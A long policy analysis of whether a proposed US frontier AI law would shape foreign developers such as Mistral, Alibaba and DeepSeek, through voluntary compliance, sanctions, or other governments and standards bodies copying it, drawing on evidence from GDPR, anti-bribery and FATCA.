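The United States has other ways to put pressure on Chinese developers. *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (Bloomberg News, 2026) describes a draft House bill that would prompt the government to consider sanctions and trade blacklisting for companies that improperly copy American models. Zhou found that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation as of October 2026, although Commerce had blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025 for other reasons. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts more congressional scrutiny of American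 companies that host Chinese open-weight models. If any of this made a Chinese developer more careful, the analyst would have to attribute the change to the sanctions or the scrutiny and leave it out of the frontier AI rule's benefits.

The FRONTIER Act might even restrict some of these tools. It makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to limit a frontier developer's model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still sanction Alibaba for stealing technology. But if it wanted to block an Alibaba model because the model could help someone build a biological weapon, Alibaba could argue that the Act requires an emergency order.

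### How much compliance to assume

On a broad reading, the FRONTIER Act reaches any developer with a sufficiently large model that serves Americans. Its definitions do not distinguish between domestic and foreign companies, and posting a model's weights counts as deployment. Members of Congress can also target Chinese AI explicitly, as in a Senate bill listed by Steptoe (2026) that would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act chose general rules instead, which suggests that they meant foreign developers to follow them too.

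Sceptics can reply that the bill would have no practical force against many foreign developers. It lacks the clear statement courts look for before applying a law abroad, a requirement to appoint an agent to receive legal papers, and a practical way to collect from a company without American assets. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and he may have had American companies in mind.

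The broad view is more convincing about what the bill's definitions cover, and the sceptical view is more convincing about what the government could enforce. An impact analysis needs both answers, because a developer's response counts as compliance if the law binds it and as spillover if it doesn't, while enforcement affects how much of a response to expect. Agencies often assume full compliance, as the EPA did for countries that joined the ozone treaty. That assumption would be reasonable for Mistral, which has an American office and wants American business customers. For a developer like DeepSeek, the analyst should assume much less, perhaps only what American hosts and app stores could require.

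## Will foreign companies comply voluntarily?

A foreign developer may follow a US rule that nobody can enforce against it because doing so is profitable. DeepSeek might test whether its models can help users make biological weapons if American companies would not buy from it otherwise. Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect is the best-known account of when this happens. Most research applying it to AI is about whether the EU's AI Act will spread, so an analyst has to work out what changes when the rule is American.

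In Bradford's theory, a company already has to meet a strict rule in one market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, say the company decides whether to stay in that market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a non-compliant version for other countries. The rule spreads only if the company stays and sells the compliant product elsewhere too.

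Suppose selling the compliant version abroad would lose the company *L* in revenue and add *V* in running costs, while keeping a separate version for foreign customers would cost it *D*. One version for everyone is better for the company when *L* + *V* is less than *D*. Siegmann and Anderljung's full comparison also includes the cost of meeting other countries' own rules.

This comparison leaves out much of the cost of compliance, because the company has already paid it to stay in the strict market. If Mistral were exempt from the US rule, it would have paid nothing yet and would have to weigh the whole cost of an audit against the extra business the audit brought in. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect voluntary compliance from an exempt developer than from one that the rule binds for some of its models or customers.

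### Bradford's five conditions

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) lists the conditions Bradford thought necessary for voluntary compliance. The market must be large enough that companies want to sell there. The regulator must have the capacity to write and enforce its rules. The rules must be so strict that a company that meets them will usually meet other countries' rules too. The target of the rules must be unable to escape them easily, so that regulation does not greatly reduce demand. The product must be hard to divide, or companies would make one version for the regulated market and another for everyone else.

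The US market is clearly large enough. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the US and the EU together account for more than half of the world's spending on AI. But a developer's incentive to comply depends on its own US sales, and a company that earns almost nothing from Americans can ignore the US market regardless of its size.

With its own testers and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, the US government could probably tell a good safety framework from a bad one, but it would struggle to punish a company that has no American assets. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that without enforcement, companies can ignore a rule even in the market where it applies, which leaves no compliance to spread abroad.

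The strictness of a US rule matters most for Mistral. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A US rule would therefore change Mistral's conduct only where it required more than the EU does, as the bill's yearly independent audit probably would. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung considered a "Washington Effect" unlikely because they thought the United States would most likely not adopt stricter AI rules than the EU. There is more room for such an effect in China, where the early rules they noted covered recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content, not catastrophic risk.

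The target of a US rule is the American user, who will not move abroad to use a less tested chatbot. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*, the record of a 2022 debate at a Berlin think tank, Anderljung contrasted this with corporate tax, which companies can avoid fairly easily by registering elsewhere. But open-weight models weaken the condition that users must leave the country to avoid the rule, because Americans could keep downloading a model after Alibaba stopped offering it in the United States.

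### Which safety measures cover every user

Whether the remaining condition, non-divisibility, holds depends on the safety measure. A second version of a car needs a second production line. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that code is far more flexible than a "conveyor belt". Tesla, for example, used a software update to cut back its Autopilot driver-assistance features in Europe to comply with a rule change, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

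Siegmann and Anderljung explain such cases by how early a company has to split its product into two versions, which they call forking. If a rule requires different training data, the company has to fork early and pay for two models. If it only requires a notice saying that the user is talking to a machine, the company can fork late and show the notice only to some users. The table applies this idea to the main safety measures for a frontier model.

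| Safety measure | Cost of limiting it to American users | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities during training | High, because all users get the same trained model | Everyone who uses the model |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | High, because it would take a second training run | Everyone who uses the model |
| Protecting the weights from theft | High, because a thief needs only one copy | Everyone, until the developer publishes the weights |
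| Risk framework and yearly audit | Moderate, because the developer could leave out models it does not offer in the United States | Probably most of the developer's models |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Low, if the developer uses a separate filter | Possibly only American users |
| Checking who the user is | Low | Possibly only American users |
| Monitoring use for signs of an attack | Low, and each additional user adds to the running cost | Possibly only American users |
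| Reporting incidents to the Commerce Department | Low | Possibly only incidents that involve Americans |

The formula explains the difference between testing and monitoring. Once Alibaba has tested a model for the American market, offering the same model in China adds almost nothing to its costs, while training a second one could cost millions of dollars. Monitoring, however, costs more to extend to users abroad than to restrict to Americans. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Facebook, which by one 2021 report employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators and would need more as its user base grew. A developer could avoid much of that cost abroad by looking up each user's location and monitoring only Americans.

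Frameworks and audits are in between. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply a new risk management system worldwide in many cases, because most of the cost is in setting it up. Engler was more doubtful about software built separately for each customer, such as tools that screen job applicants. He thought developers might keep performance logs everywhere, because logs are cheap and useful, but would often skip human oversight and careful data collection outside the EU. He expected much more spread on platforms like LinkedIn, whose algorithms use data from one worldwide network. A frontier model is like LinkedIn because the same trained model serves every country, but the filters and checks around it are more like the hiring software.

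Divisibility also affects how much a measure protects Americans. If DeepSeek's chatbot refused to help with cyberattacks only when the user was in the United States, an attacker in another country, or one in Ohio using software that hides their location, could still use it against a hospital in Ohio. The measures that are easiest to limit to one country therefore protect Americans least when a developer does limit them.

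Even a measure that covers the whole model may do less than the table suggests. Testing prevents harm only if the developer acts on the results, and the developer might respond to a bad result by adding a filter only for American users. A developer could also release a model in China first and test it months later, before the American release. For an open-weight model, this delay would defeat the purpose of the test, because Americans could download the untested version as soon as it came out in China.

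A developer that publishes a model's weights can't easily give each country a different version, because anyone can share the file. If Moonshot trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and publishes the weights, people in every country get a model that refuses, though they can still train the refusals away. So a US rule could have an unusually wide effect on how a developer tests and trains an open-weight model, but almost no effect on how people use it after release.

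### What companies have done since the AI Act

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to follow parts of the AI Act outside Europe. They were most confident about medical devices and other products that already had to meet EU safety rules, and thought companies might plausibly do the same for general-purpose models if compliance required changes to training. Engler expected the Act to have a limited effect abroad. They disagreed less than it sounds, and Anderljung suggested in their debate that he and Engler might differ mainly in how they summarized their views.

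In August 2024, the year the EU adopted the act, Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally follow the act at home too. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* said it was too soon to measure the act's effect but argued that Bradford's theory might overestimate it. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reported little global impact and quoted scholars who blamed the act's complexity. Almada also warned that if compliance was too burdensome, companies might lobby against strict rules or offer a different product in each market.

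*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Brussels Times, is more optimistic. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. American companies were the largest group among these. This is evidence that foreign companies pay attention to the act, but they may mention it because it binds them. The act covers foreign companies that sell AI products in the EU, and some whose AI systems produce output used there. De facto spread would require companies to change how they treat customers outside the EU, and a mention in a disclosure does not show that. The article also says that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by building Europe-only versions of their products.

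### American companies abroad

Much of the evidence for the Brussels effect comes from American companies that applied European rules in the United States. The equivalent for a US rule would be Mistral applying American requirements in France, or Alibaba applying them in China.

Voluntary compliance by foreign companies is easy to confuse with an American company following American rules abroad. OpenAI's customers in Lyon would also benefit from better testing, but the analyst should already have counted that as a change in domestic conduct. The same applies to Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company.

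The American companies in these examples also had a lot of revenue at stake in Europe. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A US rule would have similar influence on a foreign developer only if Americans bought a similar share of its products.

### How much foreign developers earn from Americans

Mistral has the most obvious reason to please American customers, since it works with American companies such as Cisco. But many of its best-known customers are French, including the bank BNP Paribas and the shipping company CMA CGM. Some European customers choose Mistral because they want to depend less on American technology, and they may not care whether it meets American standards. Mistral does not publish its revenue by country, so an analyst would have to ask the company or its customers how much American business matters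 to it.

American companies use Chinese models more than their spending on them suggests. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. That year, OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, studied its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of that traffic on average, measured by the amount of text. This is only a rough guide to American use because OpenRouter has customers worldwide, and the study doesn't cover 2026 or the many companies that run models on their own servers.

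A developer isn't automatically paid when someone downloads its model. If an American company runs Qwen on a rented American server, the server's owner gets the rent and Alibaba may get nothing. A Chinese developer could therefore have millions of American users and lose very little revenue if they all left.

Suppose a developer earns $20 million a year from American customers and keeps half of it as profit. If a framework and a yearly audit would raise its chance of keeping those customers by ten percentage points, they are worth an expected $1 million a year to the developer. If the customers switched to free downloads of the same model, the framework and audit would be worth nothing, even though Americans would be using the model as much as before. These figures are invented, but estimating the real ones for each of the six companies would give analysts a much better basis for predicting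 what each would do.

Developers who give weights away usually hope to gain something, and some of those gains depend on trust. Alibaba may win cloud customers who first tried Qwen for free, and a reputation for safe models could help. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly argue that following EU rules can signal quality abroad, as the EU's CE safety mark does for buyers in Australia and New Zealand. American banks might come to treat an American-style audit the same way, but few are likely to choose Alibaba's cloud over Amazon's or Microsoft's for sensitive work, even with an audit.

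In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules were unlikely to influence Chinese companies, because the largest ones mostly did not operate outside China and those that did tended to have separate products for foreign markets. ByteDance, for example, offers TikTok abroad and a different app, Douyin, in China. The claim that the largest companies mostly stay out of foreign markets is less true now that Chinese open-weight models are popular, but so far this seems to have brought the developers American users more than American income.

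### How bans remove the reward

A Chinese developer also can't be sure that the United States would let it keep any customers it won. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices. They were worried about spying and access to Americans' data, and a better test for biological weapons risk would not have addressed either concern.

Federal proposals would go further. The House bill on copying American models, which Bloomberg News described in April 2026, could lead to sanctions on the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A report by the House China committee recommended that the Commerce Department consider adding all three to its blacklist. Both proposals are about copying, so a developer could test its models as carefully as OpenAI does and still face penalties.

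The two penalties would affect incentives differently. Commerce's blacklist restricts what American companies can sell to the developer, such as chips, but does not by itself stop Americans from using its models. Sanctions under emergency economic powers could block payments, and then the developer would have no American revenue to protect by complying. Another bill, reported in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open-weight models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. That bill might reward a careful developer if the government rated each model separately, but not if it warned against Chinese models in general.

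A possible ban reduces the value of compliance even before anyone imposes it. If the developer in the example thought there was a 40 percent chance of losing its American customers whatever it did, the audit would be worth $600,000 a year instead of $1 million. If it were certain of a ban, it would expect compliance to earn it nothing from American customers.

Being under threat could give Chinese AI developers more reason to show that they are responsible, but TikTok's experience has probably made them doubt that this would protect them. TikTok says it spent more than $1.5 billion on a plan to keep American users' data in the United States under an American company's supervision. Congress still passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Mistral faces no comparable threat, which is another reason to expect more voluntary compliance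 from it than from DeepSeek.

### What studies of cars found

Researchers have tested for the California effect in the car industry, where the idea came from. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2012 study by Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, who found evidence that countries with more multinational companies and more imports were more likely to have strict car emission standards. Eri Saikawa's 2013 work on many countries also linked the spread of these standards to trade.

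These studies support the idea that strict standards spread through business ties. But they explain which countries passed strict laws, so they are better evidence about governments than about voluntary compliance. If Brazil requires cleaner cars and Volkswagen sells them there, Volkswagen is obeying Brazilian law. To measure de facto spread, a researcher would have to look at the cars companies sold in countries that still had weaker standards. A government can also stop imported cars at customs, whereas users can download an open-weight model directly.

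### What studies of privacy law found

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, is a more direct test because it restricts how companies collect personal data, and researchers can observe from outside how websites behave.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They counted the outside domains, such as advertising networks and analytics services, that each site contacted when it loaded, and how many of these domains responded with a cookie, a small file that can identify the same visitor later. They sorted the websites by where the owner was and whether the site had a European audience, which they judged from its web address, language and traffic. The GDPR did not legally apply to websites outside the EU with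 no European audience, which made up about 62 percent of the sample.

The table shows how much each group changed immediately after the law took effect, compared with its earlier trend.

| Website | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU, European audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU, other audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
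| Outside the EU, European audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU, other audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites that the law did not bind changed about 30 percent as much as fully European websites did. They had each contacted about 15 outside domains, and that number fell by 2.2 percent, which is equivalent to roughly one site in three dropping a single domain. Most of the change came from less popular websites, with little sign of it among the 599 sites in the sample that ranked in the world's top 1,000.

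The effect was also brief. By November 2018, the uncovered websites were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level by October. It then fell again in all four groups, possibly because Safari and Firefox had begun to block tracking cookies. Treating the immediate change as permanent would therefore overstate the spillover considerably.

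Peukert and colleagues were careful about causation because almost every website in the world could have reacted to the GDPR, which left them without a clear control group. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) found that this problem is common in studies of the law, as are differences in how well companies complied. The GDPR's reach was also unclear in 2018, so some owners of small websites may have removed trackers in case it applied to them. Foreign AI developers could likewise comply with the FRONTIER Act as a precaution, since its reach abroad is uncertain. They might then comply less strictly if a court ruled that the act did not cover them.

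*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) reaches a more sceptical conclusion about American online services. Frankenreiter tracked changes in almost 700 privacy policies to see whether companies that gave Europeans new protections also gave them to Americans. Most gave Europeans more protection than Americans. In a summary for ProMarket, he called Google's and Facebook's decisions to announce new privacy policies worldwide "outliers, not the norm", though commentators often cite them as proof of the Brussels effect.

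Both findings can be true. The average fall of 2.2 percent could come from one site in ten dropping 22 percent of its outside domains while the other nine changed nothing. The two studies also measured different things. Peukert and colleagues measured the trackers in a website's code, and it is often easiest to remove a tracker for every visitor. Frankenreiter measured written promises, and a company can easily add a paragraph that applies only to Europeans. So a site could have deleted a tracker for everyone and still refused an American's request to erase personal data.

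Results also depend on which companies are studied. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 thesis which found that 58 percent of popular websites offered Americans the rights both to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. That is much higher than Frankenreiter's result would suggest, but large companies may find a single policy more convenient. Some may also have been preparing for California's privacy law, which took effect in 2020.

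Frontier AI developers are few and large, so they may behave more like Google and Facebook than like a typical website. Even so, Frankenreiter's study is the better guide to how Mistral would handle measures it can apply customer by customer, such as identity checks. It suggests that Mistral would mostly not apply them to French customers. The tracker study is more relevant to measures that a developer builds into the model, and to developers that the rule does not bind. It gives some reason to expect a small response from them, though it may not last.

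## Will other governments and standards bodies copy the rule?

A foreign developer that doesn't need American customers still has to obey its own government. If France enacted a rule like the American one, Mistral would have to follow it at home, where regulators can visit its offices and collect fines. Adoption by other governments (de jure spread) could therefore achieve more than the small and perhaps temporary voluntary response in the privacy studies. The American rule on bribery abroad became an international one after twenty years, and the rule on foreign bank accounts did so after about four.

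### How governments come to copy a rule

The simplest route is imitation. Legislators with few AI specialists can save time by starting from a text that is already in force elsewhere.

Companies that already comply at home may also lobby other governments to copy the rule, so that their rivals face the same costs. A US rule could give OpenAI a reason to support testing requirements in France, even if it had opposed them in America.

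Governments can pressure one another, for instance by making access to their market depend on similar rules or by negotiating a treaty. Technical standards are a slower route. A committee of engineers agrees on a way to test a product, and laws in several countries later require companies to use it.

An analyst can look for copied wording in a foreign law and for lobbying in disclosure records. Standards are harder to trace to one country because delegates from many countries write them together.

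### Bribery abroad

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 banned companies from bribing foreign officials. Other major economies, including Germany and the United Kingdom, allowed such bribes and made them tax-deductible. Several senators expected the American example to help negotiators win an international agreement, but Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, describes two decades of mostly failed attempts. Talks at the United Nations broke down over Cold War politics and payments to South Africa's apartheid government. Other countries' trade negotiators did not consider bribery a trade issue. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could not agree even to recommend ending the tax deduction until 1996, and they concluded a binding convention in 1997.

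The United States barely enforced its own law while it sought a treaty, because American companies had complained that the law put them at a disadvantage. Federal agencies brought 40 cases from 1977 to 1996, then 428 from 1997 to 2016. Brewster argues that the convention let prosecutors pursue foreign rivals too, with evidence from the rivals' own governments. By the end of 2016, seven of the ten largest penalties were against foreign companies, led by Siemens at $800 million.

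The timing does not fit this account neatly. Two of the articles that Brewster cites on the rise in investigations appeared in March and May 1997, months before the convention. She also acknowledges that a 2002 law against corporate fraud gave prosecutors new tools.

American pressure was only one reason other governments changed their minds. The World Bank had long treated corruption as a political matter, but in 1996 its president began to call it an economic problem. Bribery scandals became an election issue in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The International Chamber of Commerce, whose leading members included General Electric, lobbied governments to support the convention. Brewster thinks the convention would almost certainly not exist without the FCPA, but she does not think the United States was mostly responsible for the change in how governments saw bribery.

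An analyst writing in 1977 would have had to predict all of this. Even if the prediction had been correct, discounting would have greatly reduced the benefit counted in the estimate. At a 7 percent rate, a $1 billion benefit that arrives after twenty years has a present value of about $258 million.

There is better evidence that American prosecutions led other countries to enforce their own laws. Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, found that countries in which US prosecutors had intervened were twenty times more likely to enforce their foreign bribery rules. A US case could prompt enforcement by embarrassing the company's home government or giving it evidence. But US prosecutors may have found it easier to bring cases where local authorities were already investigating, which would make their influence look larger than it was. The finding is also about enforcing existing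 rules, so it doesn't show that prosecutors lead governments to pass new ones.

Enforcement is still uneven. By the end of 2024, the convention's 46 parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, but 16 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25* reports that the number of countries actively enforcing the convention fell from seven in 2018 to two in 2022.

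Whether other countries keep enforcing a copied rule may also depend on whether the United States keeps enforcing the original. Anticor.world (2026) summarizes an OECD review of 31 bribery cases that countries resolved jointly between 2008 and 2026, and US authorities took part in all of them. President Trump paused new enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it that June under narrower guidelines.

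Companies rarely admit to bribery, so it is hard to measure whether the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention reduced it. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2018) asked foreign companies in Vietnam how many items on a list applied to them, but not which ones. After the OECD began stricter monitoring in 2010, companies from member countries reduced their bribery relative to competitors from other countries. However, the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* reports that the competitors' bribery increased enough to offset the improvement. An agency that counted only the companies bound by the convention would have claimed a large benefit when there may have been none.

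### Foreign bank accounts

The tax rule spread faster because Congress attached a penalty that foreign banks could not easily avoid. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 requires foreign financial institutions to report accounts held by US residents to the US tax authorities. An institution that refuses loses 30 percent of the payments it receives from US sources.

Luxembourg and Austria had resisted a similar system within Europe for years. Under a 2003 EU law, most member states automatically told one another about the interest their residents earned abroad, but Luxembourg and Austria kept their bank secrecy and collected a withholding tax instead. Hakelberg (2014), in *The Power Politics of International Tax Cooperation*, argues that the United States ended this resistance. FATCA's penalty pushed both countries into agreements to share account information with Washington,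 and a 2011 EU directive then obliged them to offer other member states the same cooperation they gave an outside country.

In 2013, Luxembourg's prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, announced that his country would join the European exchange of bank information from 2015, citing the "radical position of the United States" and the international trend. But Luxembourg and Austria delayed their formal consent to a stricter EU law while they waited for Switzerland to accept similar terms.

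Banks then helped turn the American system into an international one, as Achim Pross, who led the work at the OECD, describes in *How tax transparency went global*. Banks accepted that they would have to report accounts but worried that every country would design its own system, so they asked for a single global standard. Five large European countries agreed to exchange with one another the kind of information they were already going to give the United States. The G20 backed the plan in September 2013, and by the end of 2014, 93 jurisdictions had committed to the resulting Common Reporting Standard. These figures measure how far the standard spread, not how much tax evasion it stopped.

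Ruth Mason, a tax law professor at the University of Virginia, put more weight on cooperation than Hakelberg did, arguing that agreements between the United States and other governments were the key to carrying out FATCA. Both explanations are plausible, since the penalty gave banks a reason to build reporting systems, and other governments could then use those systems to collect their own taxes.

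According to *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). An American law inspired the standard, but the United States never adopted it. The same thing happened with the international standard for double-hull tankers.

### What leverage a frontier AI rule has

The table compares the two cases with a rule under the FRONTIER Act.

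| Source of influence | Bribery | Bank accounts | Frontier AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases against foreign companies | Strong after 1997 | Minor | Weak against developers without American assets |
| Control over something companies need | Minor | Strong, through the 30 percent charge | None in the bill |
| Lobbying by companies already bound | Helped win the convention | Helped create a single standard | Possible |
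| Benefits to the copying government | Less corruption and fewer scandals | More tax revenue | Fewer catastrophes, though other countries share the benefit |

The bill has nothing like FATCA's 30 percent charge. If it did, a developer with $20 million a year in American revenue could lose $6 million, but one whose models Americans download for free would lose nothing. The United States controls many of the advanced chips that Chinese developers want, so the Commerce Department could in principle offer export licenses to companies that adopted American safety tests. The analyst would then have to credit any improvement to the export policy, not the bill.

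A US prosecution is most likely to prompt enforcement abroad if the foreign government already has a similar law. If the Attorney General sued Mistral over a missing incident report, European regulators might look more closely at whether Mistral was also breaking the EU's AI Act. Kaczmarek and Newman's result gives some reason to expect this, but it is much weaker evidence about countries that have no equivalent rule to enforce.

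Lobbying may be the most promising of these. American developers already face several state laws and the AI Act, so they have the same reason as the banks to want a single standard. They might also want that standard to be weak. The OECD simplified several checks on account holders after consulting businesses, and AI companies would presumably ask for similar concessions.

I doubt that a frontier AI rule would spread as quickly as FATCA did, because a government that joined the tax standard could expect to collect more tax, while one considering AI testing rules could free ride on other countries' efforts.

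### Copying from Sacramento

American states have copied one another's AI bills quickly, but not all the copying started with SB 53. California and New York both drew on SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the legislature could not have copied the final California law.

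The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's law with New York's bill as they stood that autumn. New York's bill, unlike California's law, banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its penalties reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline.

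SB 1047, which was vetoed, required yearly independent audits, but California legislators left them out of its replacement, SB 53. The audit requirements in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act may therefore draw more on SB 1047 than on SB 53.

Unusual details are the best evidence of copying. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophe using almost identical thresholds for casualties and damage, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is weaker evidence, because President Biden had already used it in an October 2023 executive order. An analyst who relied on that number could wrongly credit California for South Korea's rules on high-performance AI, which also use 10²⁶. South Korea's parliament passed the underlying law in December 2024, nine months before SB 53.

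Some commentators nevertheless expect SB 53 to spread abroad. Mark Jacobsen, a partner at a Singapore law firm, wrote about a "Sacramento Effect" in TSMP's *California Dreaming* (2026). He predicted that research facilities in cities such as Tokyo, Seoul and Mumbai would adopt safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting in some form. He named no foreign law that had borrowed from SB 53, and he wrongly said that SB 53 requires third-party audits.

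*Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, also predicts global repercussions because 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. But those companies' conduct is a domestic effect, not a foreign spillover. Newsom has encouraged other jurisdictions to use SB 53 as a blueprint. To find out whether any have, an analyst would need to compare its wording with that of foreign bills introduced since September 2025 and read what the drafters said about their sources.

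### Technical standards

An American testing method could spread even if no foreign legislature copied the US rule. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and develops voluntary guidance. If Commerce wrote one of the center's tests into the minimum requirements for risk frameworks, developers and auditors would gain experience with it. American delegates could propose the test as an international standard, and foreign regulators could later require companies to follow that standard.

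The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and describes how an organization should manage its AI systems. An auditor can certify that a company assesses risks and reviews its own performance, but the certificate does not show that a model would refuse to help someone make a weapon. A standard for testing dangerous abilities would do more to prevent catastrophes, but it would be harder to write because publishing the details of some tests could be dangerous.

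An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. National standards bodies vote on it, and China's standards body takes part in the AI committee, so American delegates would need support from other countries. World Trade Organization rules could help the standard spread, because they generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. But those rules cover goods, and it is unclear whether a downloaded model counts as a good.

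Government testers can work together more quickly. In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members included France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. China was not a founding member. Members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ. French testers could adopt an American method through the network and use it on Mistral's models, but the network cannot require them to. A method that all the members use might also have come from the British institute. To count France's adoption of a method as a benefit of the US rule, an analyst would need to show that the rule, and not just cooperation among testers, led to it.

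The verifiers that Commerce would license under the FRONTIER Act could also develop methods that others use. A firm that had assessed OpenAI could offer the same assessment in Paris, and European regulators might accept its reports. This is more likely if verifiers publish their methods, which Commerce could require in its licensing regulations. Developers might object that publishing them would reveal their security measures or make the tests easier to game.

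Verifiers would probably take years to develop a common practice. Only very large developers would need a verifier, so there would be few assessments to learn from at first. Two competent verifiers could also weigh the same model's benefits and risks differently. Foreign regulators might reasonably wait to see whether the assessments were consistent before relying on them.

### When a copy misses the purpose

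A government can copy the text of a rule without getting its benefits. Almada and Radu made this argument about the EU's AI Act in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024). The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it relied mainly on its power to regulate the single market and modelled the act on product safety law. That approach treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. It works better for faulty machines than for violations of rights, some of which are hard to quantify or consist of many small harms that add up.

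Most other countries don't have the EU's legal constraints, but those with little technical expertise might copy the EU's AI Act and reproduce its gaps. Almada and Radu thought this was less likely than companies spreading the same weaknesses by following the act worldwide. They also warned that the EU was pushing for a Council of Europe treaty on AI to resemble the act, which could stop the treaty from filling those gaps.

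Their concern applies less directly to catastrophic risk, because deaths and property damage fit the product safety approach fairly well. But a copied American rule could fail for other reasons. A government that copied SB 53's publication requirement without comparable enforcement might receive many documents but prevent little harm. A copy of the computing threshold could also miss capable models trained with less computation, as the original would have missed DeepSeek's V3.

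The value of a foreign law therefore depends on which developers it covers, what it makes them change and how well regulators enforce it. An analyst who gave every party to the bribery convention equal credit would have assigned about a third of the total credit to the 16 without a single sanction.

The act's influence may also depend less on market power than Bradford's theory suggests. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes an alternative called experimentalist governance, in which governments share broad goals but are unsure how to achieve them. Each government tries its own approach, watches the others' results and copies what seems to work. They may eventually adopt similar rules, or keep different ones because their circumstances differ. The article argues that this suits AI because its risks are uncertain and because much of the AI Act sets out procedures whose details regulators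 still have to work out.

I think this better describes the American evidence so far. Illinois enacted an audit requirement that California had rejected, and the FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain how they use international practices as well as national ones. If the US audits exposed serious failures, France might adopt them because they worked, even if Mistral had no American customers. But if the audits found nothing useful, that would discourage France from copying them.

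When several governments are experimenting with rules, it is also harder to tell how much credit the US rule deserves. France might have tested audits itself a year later, in which case the American experience would only have brought its decision forward. French regulators might also combine an American audit method with a British test and a European reporting requirement. An analyst would then need a way to estimate how much of the improvement came from the American method.

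### Would China follow?

China's response matters most, since five of the six main foreign developers are Chinese, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would copy a US rule. Chinese officials may see little to gain from adopting an American law, given US chip controls and proposed sanctions, and they have their own AI rules to build on. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* suggests that DeepSeek's success made China more confident in its own AI and less interested in collaborating on regulation.

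However, China has sometimes accepted rules that began in the United States. It committed to the Common Reporting Standard, with its first exchanges due by 2018. It also made bribing foreign officials a crime in 2011, although it has not joined the OECD convention.

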